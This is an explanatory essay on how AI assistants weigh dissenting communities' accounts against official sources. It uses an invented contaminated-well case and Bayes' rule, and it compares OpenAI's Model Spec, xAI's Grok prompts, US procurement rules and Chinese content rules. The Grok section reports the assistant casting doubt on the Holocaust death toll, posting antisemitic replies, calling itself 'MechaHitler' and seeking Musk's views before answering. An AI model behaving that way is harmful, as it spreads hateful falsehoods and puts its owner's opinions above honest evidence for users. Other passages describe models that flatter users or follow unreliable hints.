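# How AI assistants should treat dissenting communities whose accounts diverge from mainstream sources

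## The problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how text continues. Some users belong to communities whose accounts of an illness, a local hazard or a past event conflict with what health agencies, courts, scientists or newspapers say. Some of these accounts have turned out to be right and many wrong, and there is often no quick way to tell which when a user asks about one.

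In an invented case, Noreen lives on a road of about thirty houses that get their water from private wells, half a mile from a metal-plating works. She tells an AI assistant that everybody on the road knows solvent from the works is in the water and is making people ill. The county health department denies it. She asks whether her children should keep drinking the tap water.

If the wells do contain solvent, an assistant that repeats the department's statement and adds that worry is understandable has dismissed a true account, and the children keep drinking the water. If the wells are clean, an assistant that tells Noreen she is right, and that officials often hide such things, has endorsed a false account. She may buy a filter she can't afford or stop listening to the department when it is correct, and nobody looks for the real cause of the rashes.

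These two errors trade off against each other. An assistant that always sided with the institution would never endorse a false dissenting account, but it would dismiss every true one. Always siding with the community would have the opposite result. Smaller shifts toward either side also exchange one error for the other, so to make fewer of both, the assistant has to get better at telling true dissenting accounts from false ones. A vague answer doesn't avoid the problem either, because Noreen still has to choose between tap and bottled water tonight.

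### The basic terms

The residents of Noreen's road form a *dissenting community*, a group whose shared account of events, illness or history conflicts with that of recognised institutions. Patients with a disputed diagnosis may also form one, as may parents who blame a vaccine for their children's autism. The county health department is a *mainstream source*, an institution that people widely treat as authoritative, like a court, a university or an established newspaper. Both terms leave open who is right on any given point.

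*Testimony* is any statement that someone offers as a report of how things are, so the department's press release and Noreen's message are both testimony. Some philosophers define the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out C. A. J. Coady's definition, which requires the speaker to have the competence, authority or credentials to speak truly on the matter. Under that definition, we would have to settle whether Noreen knew what she was talking about before we could say whether her message was testimony, and her knowledge is the point in dispute. Elizabeth Fricker's broader definition avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict the subject or the speaker's relation to it.

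Groups also testify, sometimes to things that none of their members knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a United Nations population commission whose 47 members divided up the research for a report. Until the report came out, no member believed its combined claim about the whole of the Americas or had the evidence for it. The neighbours on Noreen's road may be in a similar position. One noticed a metallic taste, another has kept a diary of her son's rashes, and a third works at the plant and knows when it changed solvents. Someone who questioned only Noreen could miss much of what the neighbours collectively know, as well as any mistake they made in combining it.

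*Deference* is accepting a claim because of who makes it, without assessing the evidence oneself. Philosophers also discuss a strong form called *preemption*, in which the authority's word replaces the hearer's own reasons instead of adding to them.

### Why nobody can do without testimony

Asking an assistant to look only at the evidence and ignore who is speaking would hold it to a standard that people can't live by. Coady, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that many of us have never seen a baby born, and that most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations that show the stars to be immensely distant. Even David Hume, who was wary of credulity, held that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, cites this passage as common ground among philosophers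 who otherwise disagree.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such dependence can be rational. He noted that he believed many things without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them but not for all, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He argued that a layperson can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert and add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. A layperson who checks the expert still depends on experts, because checking means asking other experts. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

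Hardwig requires a chain of appeals to authority to end with somebody who has the evidence. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, whether or not their views are true. If the department's statement rests on samples from all thirty wells, it is reasonable for Noreen to defer to it. If a press officer wrote it from a general assurance by the works, the chain doesn't reach anyone who has the evidence. Hardwig leaves open what he calls the "excruciating practical problem" of finding the best experts when they conflict.

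Philosophers disagree about when a hearer is justified in believing a speaker. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, while anti-reductionists let the hearer accept what the speaker says unless there is a reason to doubt it. Critics say that anti-reductionism permits gullibility and that reductionism is so strict it would rule out much of what people ordinarily know. An AI assistant risks nearly the same two errors. Reductionism is also difficult to apply because it is hard to check a speaker's record without relying on more testimony.

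An assistant depends on testimony even more than Noreen does, because she can taste the water. A model can check a proof or run a program, but its information about wells and rashes comes from what people wrote down. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a text-trained model as inheriting "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The model learns from the records of people who made assertions and answered for them, but it took no part in those exchanges, either as a hearer who trusted or as a speaker who took responsibility. The paper predicts that training will preserve general patterns in how people talk about a subject better than it preserves who said what, or what later undercut it. If so, a model may retain a claim but lose the details needed to judge it.

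### Where a model's habits about sources come from

The first influence is the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in that text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. This puts rarely written accounts at a disadvantage whether or not they are true. Official statements about safe drinking water fill thousands of pages, while Noreen's road may be discussed in only one thread on a local forum.

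*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours the truth when the text contains contradictions. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model in the core experiments gave the correct solution 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the solutions. Training therefore partly favoured correct solutions over random errors but, with one exception in a separate experiment, not over consistent ones. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and algebra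 is very different from disputed history. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that training on text will filter out a false but consistent account, whether it comes from a community or a government ministry.

Models also learn the standing of particular sources. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained a model on conflicting descriptions from two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, along with examples that matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. Encouragingly, the model learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers, which shows that a model can learn a track record from data. It is less clear whether commercial models rank real outlets by track record or by fame. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models with strong preferences among sources tend to rank them alike, and suggested shared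 web text as a possible reason. The cause is still unknown. A simple count of how often an outlet's name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" did not explain the rankings, since Fox News had high counts but ranked low.

After this first stage, developers train the model on example dialogues. People or other models then compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A habit can come almost entirely from these later stages. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the stock sentence that assistants use to deny being conscious. It was almost absent from the web text but common in the example dialogues, and training on preferences then suppressed the alternatives. A reflexive "please consult official sources" could have a similar history, though nobody seems to have traced it. Khan and colleagues provide more direct evidence on sources. Two models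 that started from the same base but went through different later training differed markedly in which sources they preferred.

Developers also write rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. It plays a crucial role in training, and the company says it "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

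Two more influences apply only when someone uses the assistant. Many assistants search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory answers from sources such as Encyclopedia Britannica and Reddit. No model consistently followed the reliable source, and some were swayed by which answer came first. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models generally preferred governments and newspapers over individuals, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference.

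The other late influence is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A hospital might use it to tell an assistant to follow national guidelines. Specific instructions seem to correct a model's habits better than general ones. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, the models' choices changed little, and sometimes for the worse. When they told one model to look for a low price among online sellers, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. A system prompt that only asks for fairness to dissenting communities may therefore achieve less than one that specifies what the model should check.

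### One policy for a very large number of people

If a county official misjudges Noreen's claim, the mistake affects one road. An assistant's training and instructions amount to a policy that applies to everyone who brings it a similar claim. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), summarising an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion and its volume of "search-like" queries, which include health questions, at about a fifth of Google's.

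When many people rely on one AI assistant, they can all be wrong together, even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the same disputed illness. If each asks a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 1,000 people get a wrong answer, and the other 9,000 can correct them. If they all ask one assistant that gives everyone the same answer and has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is still 1,000. But there is now a 10% chance that all 10,000 people are misled and none of them has a correct answer to compare with.

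Real assistants vary their answers somewhat, so the correlation is less than perfect. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured it on 50 forecasting questions. Errors by copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent opinions:

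effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten copies that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, so asking the same assistant ten times is worth little more than asking it once. The correlation between different model families was 0.40, which makes ten opinions worth about 2.2, so trying another company's assistant helps a little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, which subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast, so 0.40 is probably the safer guide.

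The Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) warns that AI systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives could create "monocultures" of knowledge and marginalise non-mainstream knowledge. It also says that AI systems should recognise when scientists have reached a firm consensus despite loud debate at the fringe. An assistant that went too far in protecting non-mainstream knowledge would fail to recognise such a consensus, and this would affect every user at once.

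### Bayes' rule in odds form

Noreen's question calls for a way to combine what the road reports with what the department says. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century result in probability theory, does this, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To turn odds of a to b back into a probability, divide a by a + b. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

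The *prior odds* of a claim are its odds before the new evidence, and the *posterior odds* are its odds afterwards. A natural starting point for the prior odds is the *base rate*, the share of similar claims that turn out to be true. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose one in ten claims like Noreen's proves correct (every number in this example is invented). The prior odds are then 1 to 9. She then reports that eleven households developed the same rash within a month. Suppose the chance of such a cluster is 60% if solvent is in the wells and 10% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives posterior odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

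The department then discloses that it sampled one well and found nothing. One sample can easily miss a patchy contaminant, so suppose a clean result has a 30% chance if there is solvent on the road and a 90% chance if there is none. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, which changes the odds from 6:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. The test should lower our confidence in the residents' account, but it doesn't rule it out. At 18%, it is easy to recommend a few weeks of bottled water while somebody samples the other wells. Taking the two pieces of evidence in the other order gives the same answer.

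If a source would make a statement whether or not it was true, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief. Examples are a department that always announces that the water is safe and a neighbour who blames the works for everything. Models do not reliably follow this rule. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) used it as the benchmark for how far a hint should shift a model's answer on multiple-choice questions. Two models moved substantially towards the hinted option even when the prompt described the hint's source as right 25% of the time, which is chance with four options. They did so even at 0%, when the hint should have counted against the option.

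The likelihood ratio has to be based on how the evidence arose. Noreen's accent and income don't affect whether she can recognise a rash, so giving her report less weight because of either is what philosophers call testimonial injustice.

The assistant can validly multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose it treated the eleven households as separate witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The combined ratio would be 2 to the eleventh power, or 2,048, and the probability would rise from 10% to over 99%. If the households had compared symptoms at a meeting before anyone wrote them down, most of that increase would be unjustified. Likewise, three official agencies that all rely on one laboratory's report provide roughly as much evidence as the report alone.

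## What developers and governments tell assistants to do

Bayes' rule is useful only to an assistant that is free to weigh the residents' reports and the department's statement on their merits. Written instructions can encourage or prevent this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes detailed rules on how its models should handle disputed questions. Elon Musk's company xAI has told its assistant, Grok, to be suspicious of the media. The US government sets conditions for the models it buys, and China's government forbids some answers regardless of the evidence for them.

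### OpenAI's rules on facts and disputes

The 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives different rules for factual and moral questions (OpenAI, 2025). On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side, but it should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

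When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant ones fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give the strongest arguments for each. It should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

These rules are easy to follow when everyone agrees on which sources are reliable, but they include no method for settling a disagreement about reliability, such as the one between Noreen and the county health department.

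A separate OpenAI rule covers "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions". The assistant should supply cultural context and represent the group respectfully. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them. The approved answer describes a council of elders that settles disputes under customary law. It explains why people value jirgas where formal courts are scarce and mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The rejected answer calls the jirga a tribal council that modern courts should probably replace.

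The rejected answer fails because it passes judgement on the institution. Neither answer has to decide a disputed fact, so the example helps little with Noreen's wells. An assistant can respect the people on her road and still find that their water is clean. If it believed them out of respect rather than because of evidence, it would give them a credibility excess, meaning more credibility than the evidence warrants.

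The 2025 edition is firmer on sensitive topics. OpenAI tells the assistant never to avoid a subject just because it is controversial, because refusing "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China still censors discussion of them. OpenAI rejects both a flat refusal and a pleasant description of the square as the historic site where Communist leaders proclaimed the People's Republic in 1949.

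The second rejected answer is a useful example for anyone judging an assistant's work, because every sentence in it could be true and it would still fail to tell the user what they wanted to know. An assistant could fail Noreen in the same way by giving her an accurate account of how counties regulate private wells.

Still, Tiananmen is an easy case because newspapers, universities and governments outside China accept that the massacre happened. An assistant can contradict the Chinese state while agreeing with nearly every other mainstream source. Noreen's assistant has no other mainstream source to agree with if the department is the only institution that has looked at her road.

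Under the rule on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, the factual content of an answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and the assistant should not change its position "solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" leaves room for the assistant to change its position in response to evidence. When Noreen writes that everybody knows the water is bad, she is stating a belief, and her certainty should not affect the answer much, but her report of eleven households with the same rash is evidence and should change it. An assistant trained too crudely against sycophancy could learn to ignore the evidence as well as the belief.

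OpenAI's guidance on delusions carries a similar risk. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition added examples of how to respond when a user expresses distress or "ungrounded beliefs". The assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. This is sensible when the user is in a manic episode. But if the assistant mistook Noreen's concern for an ungrounded belief, it would sympathize with her without helping her with her water.

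### How sure the assistant should sound

OpenAI's Model Spec tells assistants, as a rule of thumb, to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It calls for more explicit caution where a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer.

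The ranking doesn't settle how sure the assistant must be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.4 and −1 (invented numbers). If *p* is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, the average values are:

confident answer = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

hedged answer = 0.7p − 0.4(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.4

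The confident answer is better when *p* is above about 67%. If a confident wrong answer is worth −5, because children will drink contaminated water, the threshold rises to about 94%. So two developers could follow the same ranking faithfully and build assistants that sound very different.

By default, OpenAI also wants the assistant to express uncertainty in ordinary words instead of percentages. If an assistant put the chance of solvent at 18%, it should tell Noreen something like "probably not, but one sample could easily miss it", unless she asks for a number.

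### When acceptance and evidence point in different directions

The rule about dividing attention combines two standards: how widely a view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. For most questions they give the same result. Nearly everyone accepts that the Earth is round, and the evidence is overwhelming, so the flat-Earth view gets little attention under either standard. The standards give different results when an institution's account is widely accepted but poorly supported, or when a community has good evidence that few outsiders have seen. A dissenting community that is right will usually be in that position for some time before anyone confirms its account.

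Suppose 95% of what people have published about Noreen's road accepts the department's account. The department sampled one well, while the residents have paid a laboratory to test twelve, and a careful reader would put the evidence at 60 to 40 in the residents' favour. All these numbers are invented. The department's share of the assistant's attention then depends on how the assistant combines the two standards:

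| Method | Department | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 95% | 5% |
| Evidence only | 40% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Multiply the two, then rescale | 93% | 7% |

All four readings of "proportionately" are defensible, and the text gives no reason to prefer one. It also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Nearly everyone on Noreen's road accepts the residents' account, but acceptance may be low in the county as a whole, and most toxicologists have never heard of the place.

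A good argument for counting acceptance is that broad agreement among people who have examined the evidence is a strong sign that a claim is true. But this makes acceptance a kind of evidence, so treating it as a separate standard counts it twice.

Putting the rule on factual questions first might resolve the conflict. Whether a well contains solvent is a factual question, so the assistant would follow the evidence and use acceptance only for disputes about values. This is probably the most sensible reading, but OpenAI doesn't state it. The factual rule is also ambiguous. "The strongest scientific support" could mean support from the most scientists or from the best data, and a dissenting patient group may be arguing that the two differ.

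A model may lean towards widely accepted views, because training favours claims that appear often, while information about the quality of the sampling behind a claim may appear in only one appendix. A developer who wants the assistant to put evidence above acceptance should therefore say so explicitly. The assistant can still report separately how widely a view is accepted, since the user may want to know.

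### Who can override the rules

OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority, which from strongest to weakest can be root, system, developer, user or guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root or system rule. The rules on objectivity, honesty and sycophancy are at the user level, so a developer or user can override them with an explicit instruction. The rule against avoiding sensitive topics is a guideline, so context can override it without an explicit instruction.

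This gives a lot of power to any business that builds on OpenAI's models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and in the approved reply the assistant argues that position as if it were its own. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same logic, the metal-plating works could put a chatbot on its website that presents the company's view of the groundwater. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of deception, but the model is not supposed to enforce that prohibition.

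ChatGPT users have stronger protection, because the assistant there must not let outside customisation introduce biases or omissions that would undermine their ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI also promises that local versions of its own products will not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. The rule against avoiding topics is a guideline, so a local version could in principle drop it, but the honesty rule would still forbid withholding facts that would materially change the user's understanding, unless a local law required it. OpenAI has committed to telling people when it makes significant changes of that kind.

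OpenAI defends this arrangement as a way of limiting its own power. *Our approach to the model spec* argues that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry is reasonable for moral questions but less persuasive for factual ones, because a rule that gives views attention in proportion to the evidence for them already requires the model to judge that evidence.

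### What has changed since October 2025

Three revisions followed. The one of December 2025 mostly concerned teenagers. OpenAI says the revision of 18 August 2026 clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". An unsupported premise may still be true. Noreen's question, for example, assumes that there is solvent in the water, which is unsupported if nobody has tested her well. An assistant that treated every unsupported premise as false would correct some people who are right.

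The largest revision came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A dispute in which the widely accepted account conflicts with the evidence is one such situation.

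Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) also reports that the model can take a side when asked. The rule against inferring a preference matters more now that assistants remember past conversations. If ChatGPT knows that a user belongs to a residents' campaign, it can use that to explain things at the right level, but it should not assume that the user wants the campaign's version of the facts.

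The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of the older examples about Tiananmen and the flat Earth. The wording about acceptance and evidential support comes from the 2025 edition, so anyone assessing a current model should check that rule against the newest text.

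OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely they do. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

### xAI's instructions to Grok

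Grok, xAI's assistant, answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. In the published prompt for the X account, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

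Read literally, this is good advice. An assistant that checks how many wells the department sampled before accepting its statement has not deferred blindly. But the instruction only describes what to avoid. It doesn't specify what evidence should be enough to accept an official account, or require the same scepticism towards the people who reject it.

Also in May 2025, Grok told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political reasons. The figure rests on extensive evidence, including Nazi records and population data from before and after the war. Grok treated the figure's wide acceptance as a reason for suspicion. The reply fits the instruction about mainstream authority, but it also came within days of the unauthorised change, so we can't tell which, if either, caused it.

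In early July 2025 xAI added two more lines to Grok's published prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". On 8 July Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims.

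On 12 July xAI published a different explanation, saying that a software update had fed old instructions to Grok's X account for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said the instructions, not the underlying language model, had led Grok to echo extremist posts. The company removed the old code.

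That month, users also noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI, which Musk owns, had already warned the assistant against deferring to authority. The company then instructed it to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Grok's behaviour changed sharply within days of changes to its instructions, and xAI thought the instructions important enough to reverse. This doesn't prove that scepticism towards mainstream sources caused the antisemitic posts. The line about not deferring blindly had been in place for about two months without a comparable incident, and at least two sets of instructions changed in the same week. xAI reported that it had found the responsible lines by experiment, but outsiders have only its summary. A convincing test would give the same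 model the same posts many times, removing one instruction at a time. xAI has since revised the prompts, so the July 2025 wording is not a guide to Grok's current instructions.

### US rules for models that the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

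In memo M-26-04 of December 2025, the White House budget office explained how agencies should apply the order. They must require compliance with both principles in new contracts and, where practicable, add the requirement to existing ones. They had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. At a minimum, an agency must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. If a vendor fails to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules cover what the government buys, so they don't directly govern the ordinary version of an assistant that Noreen uses at home.

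The truth-seeking principle could help her if her county used a similar standard. An assistant would have to acknowledge that one sample from thirty wells is incomplete information. The principle doesn't tell the assistant to side with a government agency, either.

The neutrality principle is harder to apply. The only dogma the order names is DEI, which the administration opposes, so the government, as the buyer, has already taken a position on a contested subject. Suppose a minority community says a city systematically denied it clean water. This is a factual claim that records of pipes and spending could support or refute, but a cautious vendor might still soften its model's answer because the subject looks like DEI. The truth-seeking principle should prevent this, but the minimum requirements are documents and a complaints channel, which don't measure how a model handles such a claim.

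### China's content rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their services must not generate content that, among other things, incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article calls for effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, but it makes no exception to the prohibitions for true content.

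In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that turned these duties into tests. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including ones about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A provider therefore can't comply by having its model refuse all political questions.

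For the events of 1989, this amounts to requiring deference to the state. The Tiananmen Mothers, relatives of people killed around Tiananmen Square, have collected the names of more than 200 victims and asked the government for a full account. This dissenting community has names, dates and places to support its testimony. A provider in China would take a serious legal risk if its assistant repeated the group's findings. It would be much safer for the assistant to refuse to answer or to give a harmless description of the square, the two responses that OpenAI rejects.

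When such rules require an assistant to support the authorities, its support is no evidence that they are right, because it would support them even if they were wrong. The same is true of a company chatbot instructed to defend the company.

### The instructions compared

| Text | Institutions | Minority or dissenting views | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025 (OpenAI) | Use reliable sources and emphasise the strongest scientific support | Share attention by acceptance and evidential support; describe less mainstream traditions with respect | Express it when it should affect what the user does; avoid percentages by default |
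| Model Spec revisions, August and October 2026 (OpenAI; Newsroom America) | Objectivity remains a strong default | Take a perspective on request, without guessing which one the user wants | Clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises |
| Grok's published prompts, May to July 2025 | Do not defer blindly to mainstream authority; assume that subjective media viewpoints are biased | Do not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated (later removed) | Be extremely sceptical |
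| Executive Order 14319 and memo M-26-04 | Prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Do not favour "ideological dogmas" | Acknowledge it where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory |
| China's *Interim Measures* and the 2024 technical document | Uphold core socialist values | Do not generate content that threatens state power, unity or stability | Take measures to improve accuracy and reliability |

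## Separating what a community has seen from what it concludes

An assistant that is free to follow the evidence still first has to separate the residents' account and the department's account into individual claims, because different claims call for different evidence. Suppose Noreen writes again to say that her son has had an itchy rash since March. She says that the works changed solvents in February, and that the new solvent has reached the wells and caused the rash. She adds that the department knows this and is protecting the works, and that no family should have to live with such a risk. She could be right about half of this and wrong about the rest.

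### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Noreen's example | Who is well placed to know | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | My son has had an itchy rash since March | The boy and the people who live with him | Diaries, photographs and medical notes from the time |
| Event | The works changed solvents; solvent has reached the wells | Whoever was there, or whoever measured | Delivery records, laboratory tests of the water |
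| Cause | The solvent caused the rash | Often nobody, until someone makes a comparison | Comparing people with and without the exposure, ideally without their knowing which group they are in |
| Motive | The department is protecting the works | People inside the department | Emails, minutes, staff testimony, decisions in similar cases |
| Value | No family should have to live with this risk | No one has the final word, but those who bear the risk know best what it costs them | Argument, plus the facts on which the judgement depends |

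Noreen and her son know more about the rash than anyone at the department. They may misremember when it started, so a diary entry from March is more reliable than a recollection in September. But an official who has never met the boy has no grounds for denying that he itches. An assistant should normally accept reports like this, and giving them less credence out of prejudice about the speaker would be testimonial injustice.

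The neighbour who works at the plant may have seen the new drums arrive, but nobody on the road can tell by looking whether the solvent has reached the wells. The department can't tell either until it takes samples.

Causes are harder to establish, because a causal claim is partly about something that didn't happen. If the solvent caused the boy's rash, he would not have had it without the solvent. Nobody can observe the same spring without the solvent, so someone has to find a comparison, such as similar children on clean water. The department's announcement that the water is making nobody ill is also a causal claim, and one clean sample doesn't establish it.

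A community's claim about motive can be wrong without making the rest of its account wrong. The department may be honest but mistaken about the water because it happened to sample the one clean well. It may also be right about the water despite being evasive.

People combine these claims in ordinary speech. "The water gave him a rash" both reports an experience and asserts a cause. Officials also combine them when they call residents' concerns unfounded, which denies the cause but can sound like denying the rash. Separating the claims also matters when applying Bayes' rule, because the same evidence has a different likelihood ratio for each. Noreen's diary is strong evidence that her son has a rash, weaker evidence that the water caused it, and almost no evidence that the department is hiding anything.

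### Electromagnetic hypersensitivity

Some people report headaches, poor sleep, fatigue, tinnitus and other symptoms that they attribute to mobile phones, Wi-Fi and other sources of electromagnetic fields. *Electrohypersensitivity* (De Vocht and Röösli, 2025) lists surveys in which between 1.5% (Sweden, 1997) and 13% (Taiwan, 2007) of people said they had this condition, though only a small minority suffer severely in daily life.

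In 2005 the World Health Organization described the symptoms that some people attribute to electromagnetic fields as "certainly real" and sometimes disabling, but found no scientific basis for linking them to the fields. The UK Health Security Agency takes the same position in *Electromagnetic fields*, updated in May 2026.

The dispute is therefore about the cause. One common version of the causal claim is easy to test, because many sufferers say they react within minutes. In a *provocation trial*, researchers switch a source on and off and record what participants feel. Everyone knows when the source is on in an open session, but neither the participant nor the experimenter knows in a double-blind session. Symptoms caused by the field should follow it in both sessions, while symptoms caused by the belief that the field is on should follow it only in the open session.

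Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, ran open and double-blind sessions at the University of Essex. Participants sat five metres from a hidden antenna that sent out one of two types of phone signal or nothing. In the open session, 56 people who considered themselves sensitive reported a median of five symptoms with either signal and two without. In the double-blind sessions, which 44 of them completed, the medians were 3 and 3.3 with the signals and 3 without. The 115 people in the comparison group who completed the double-blind sessions reported few symptoms in any condition.

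In the longer blinded sessions, the sensitive group was right 59.8% of the time about whether the antenna was on. Someone who always answered "on" would have scored higher, at 67%, because the antenna was on in two sessions out of three.

The sensitive group did report feeling more agitated under the newer of the two signals, even when blinded. Eltiti and colleagues attribute this to the order of the sessions, since nearly half the group received that signal in their first long blinded session, when they were most nervous. Cohen, Carlo and colleagues (2008), a group of campaigners and researchers, disputed this explanation in a letter, *Sensitivity to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals*, and argued that the participants had reacted to both signals. The order explanation is plausible, but the trial recruited far fewer sensitive people than the 132 planned, and dividing them by session left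 small groups.

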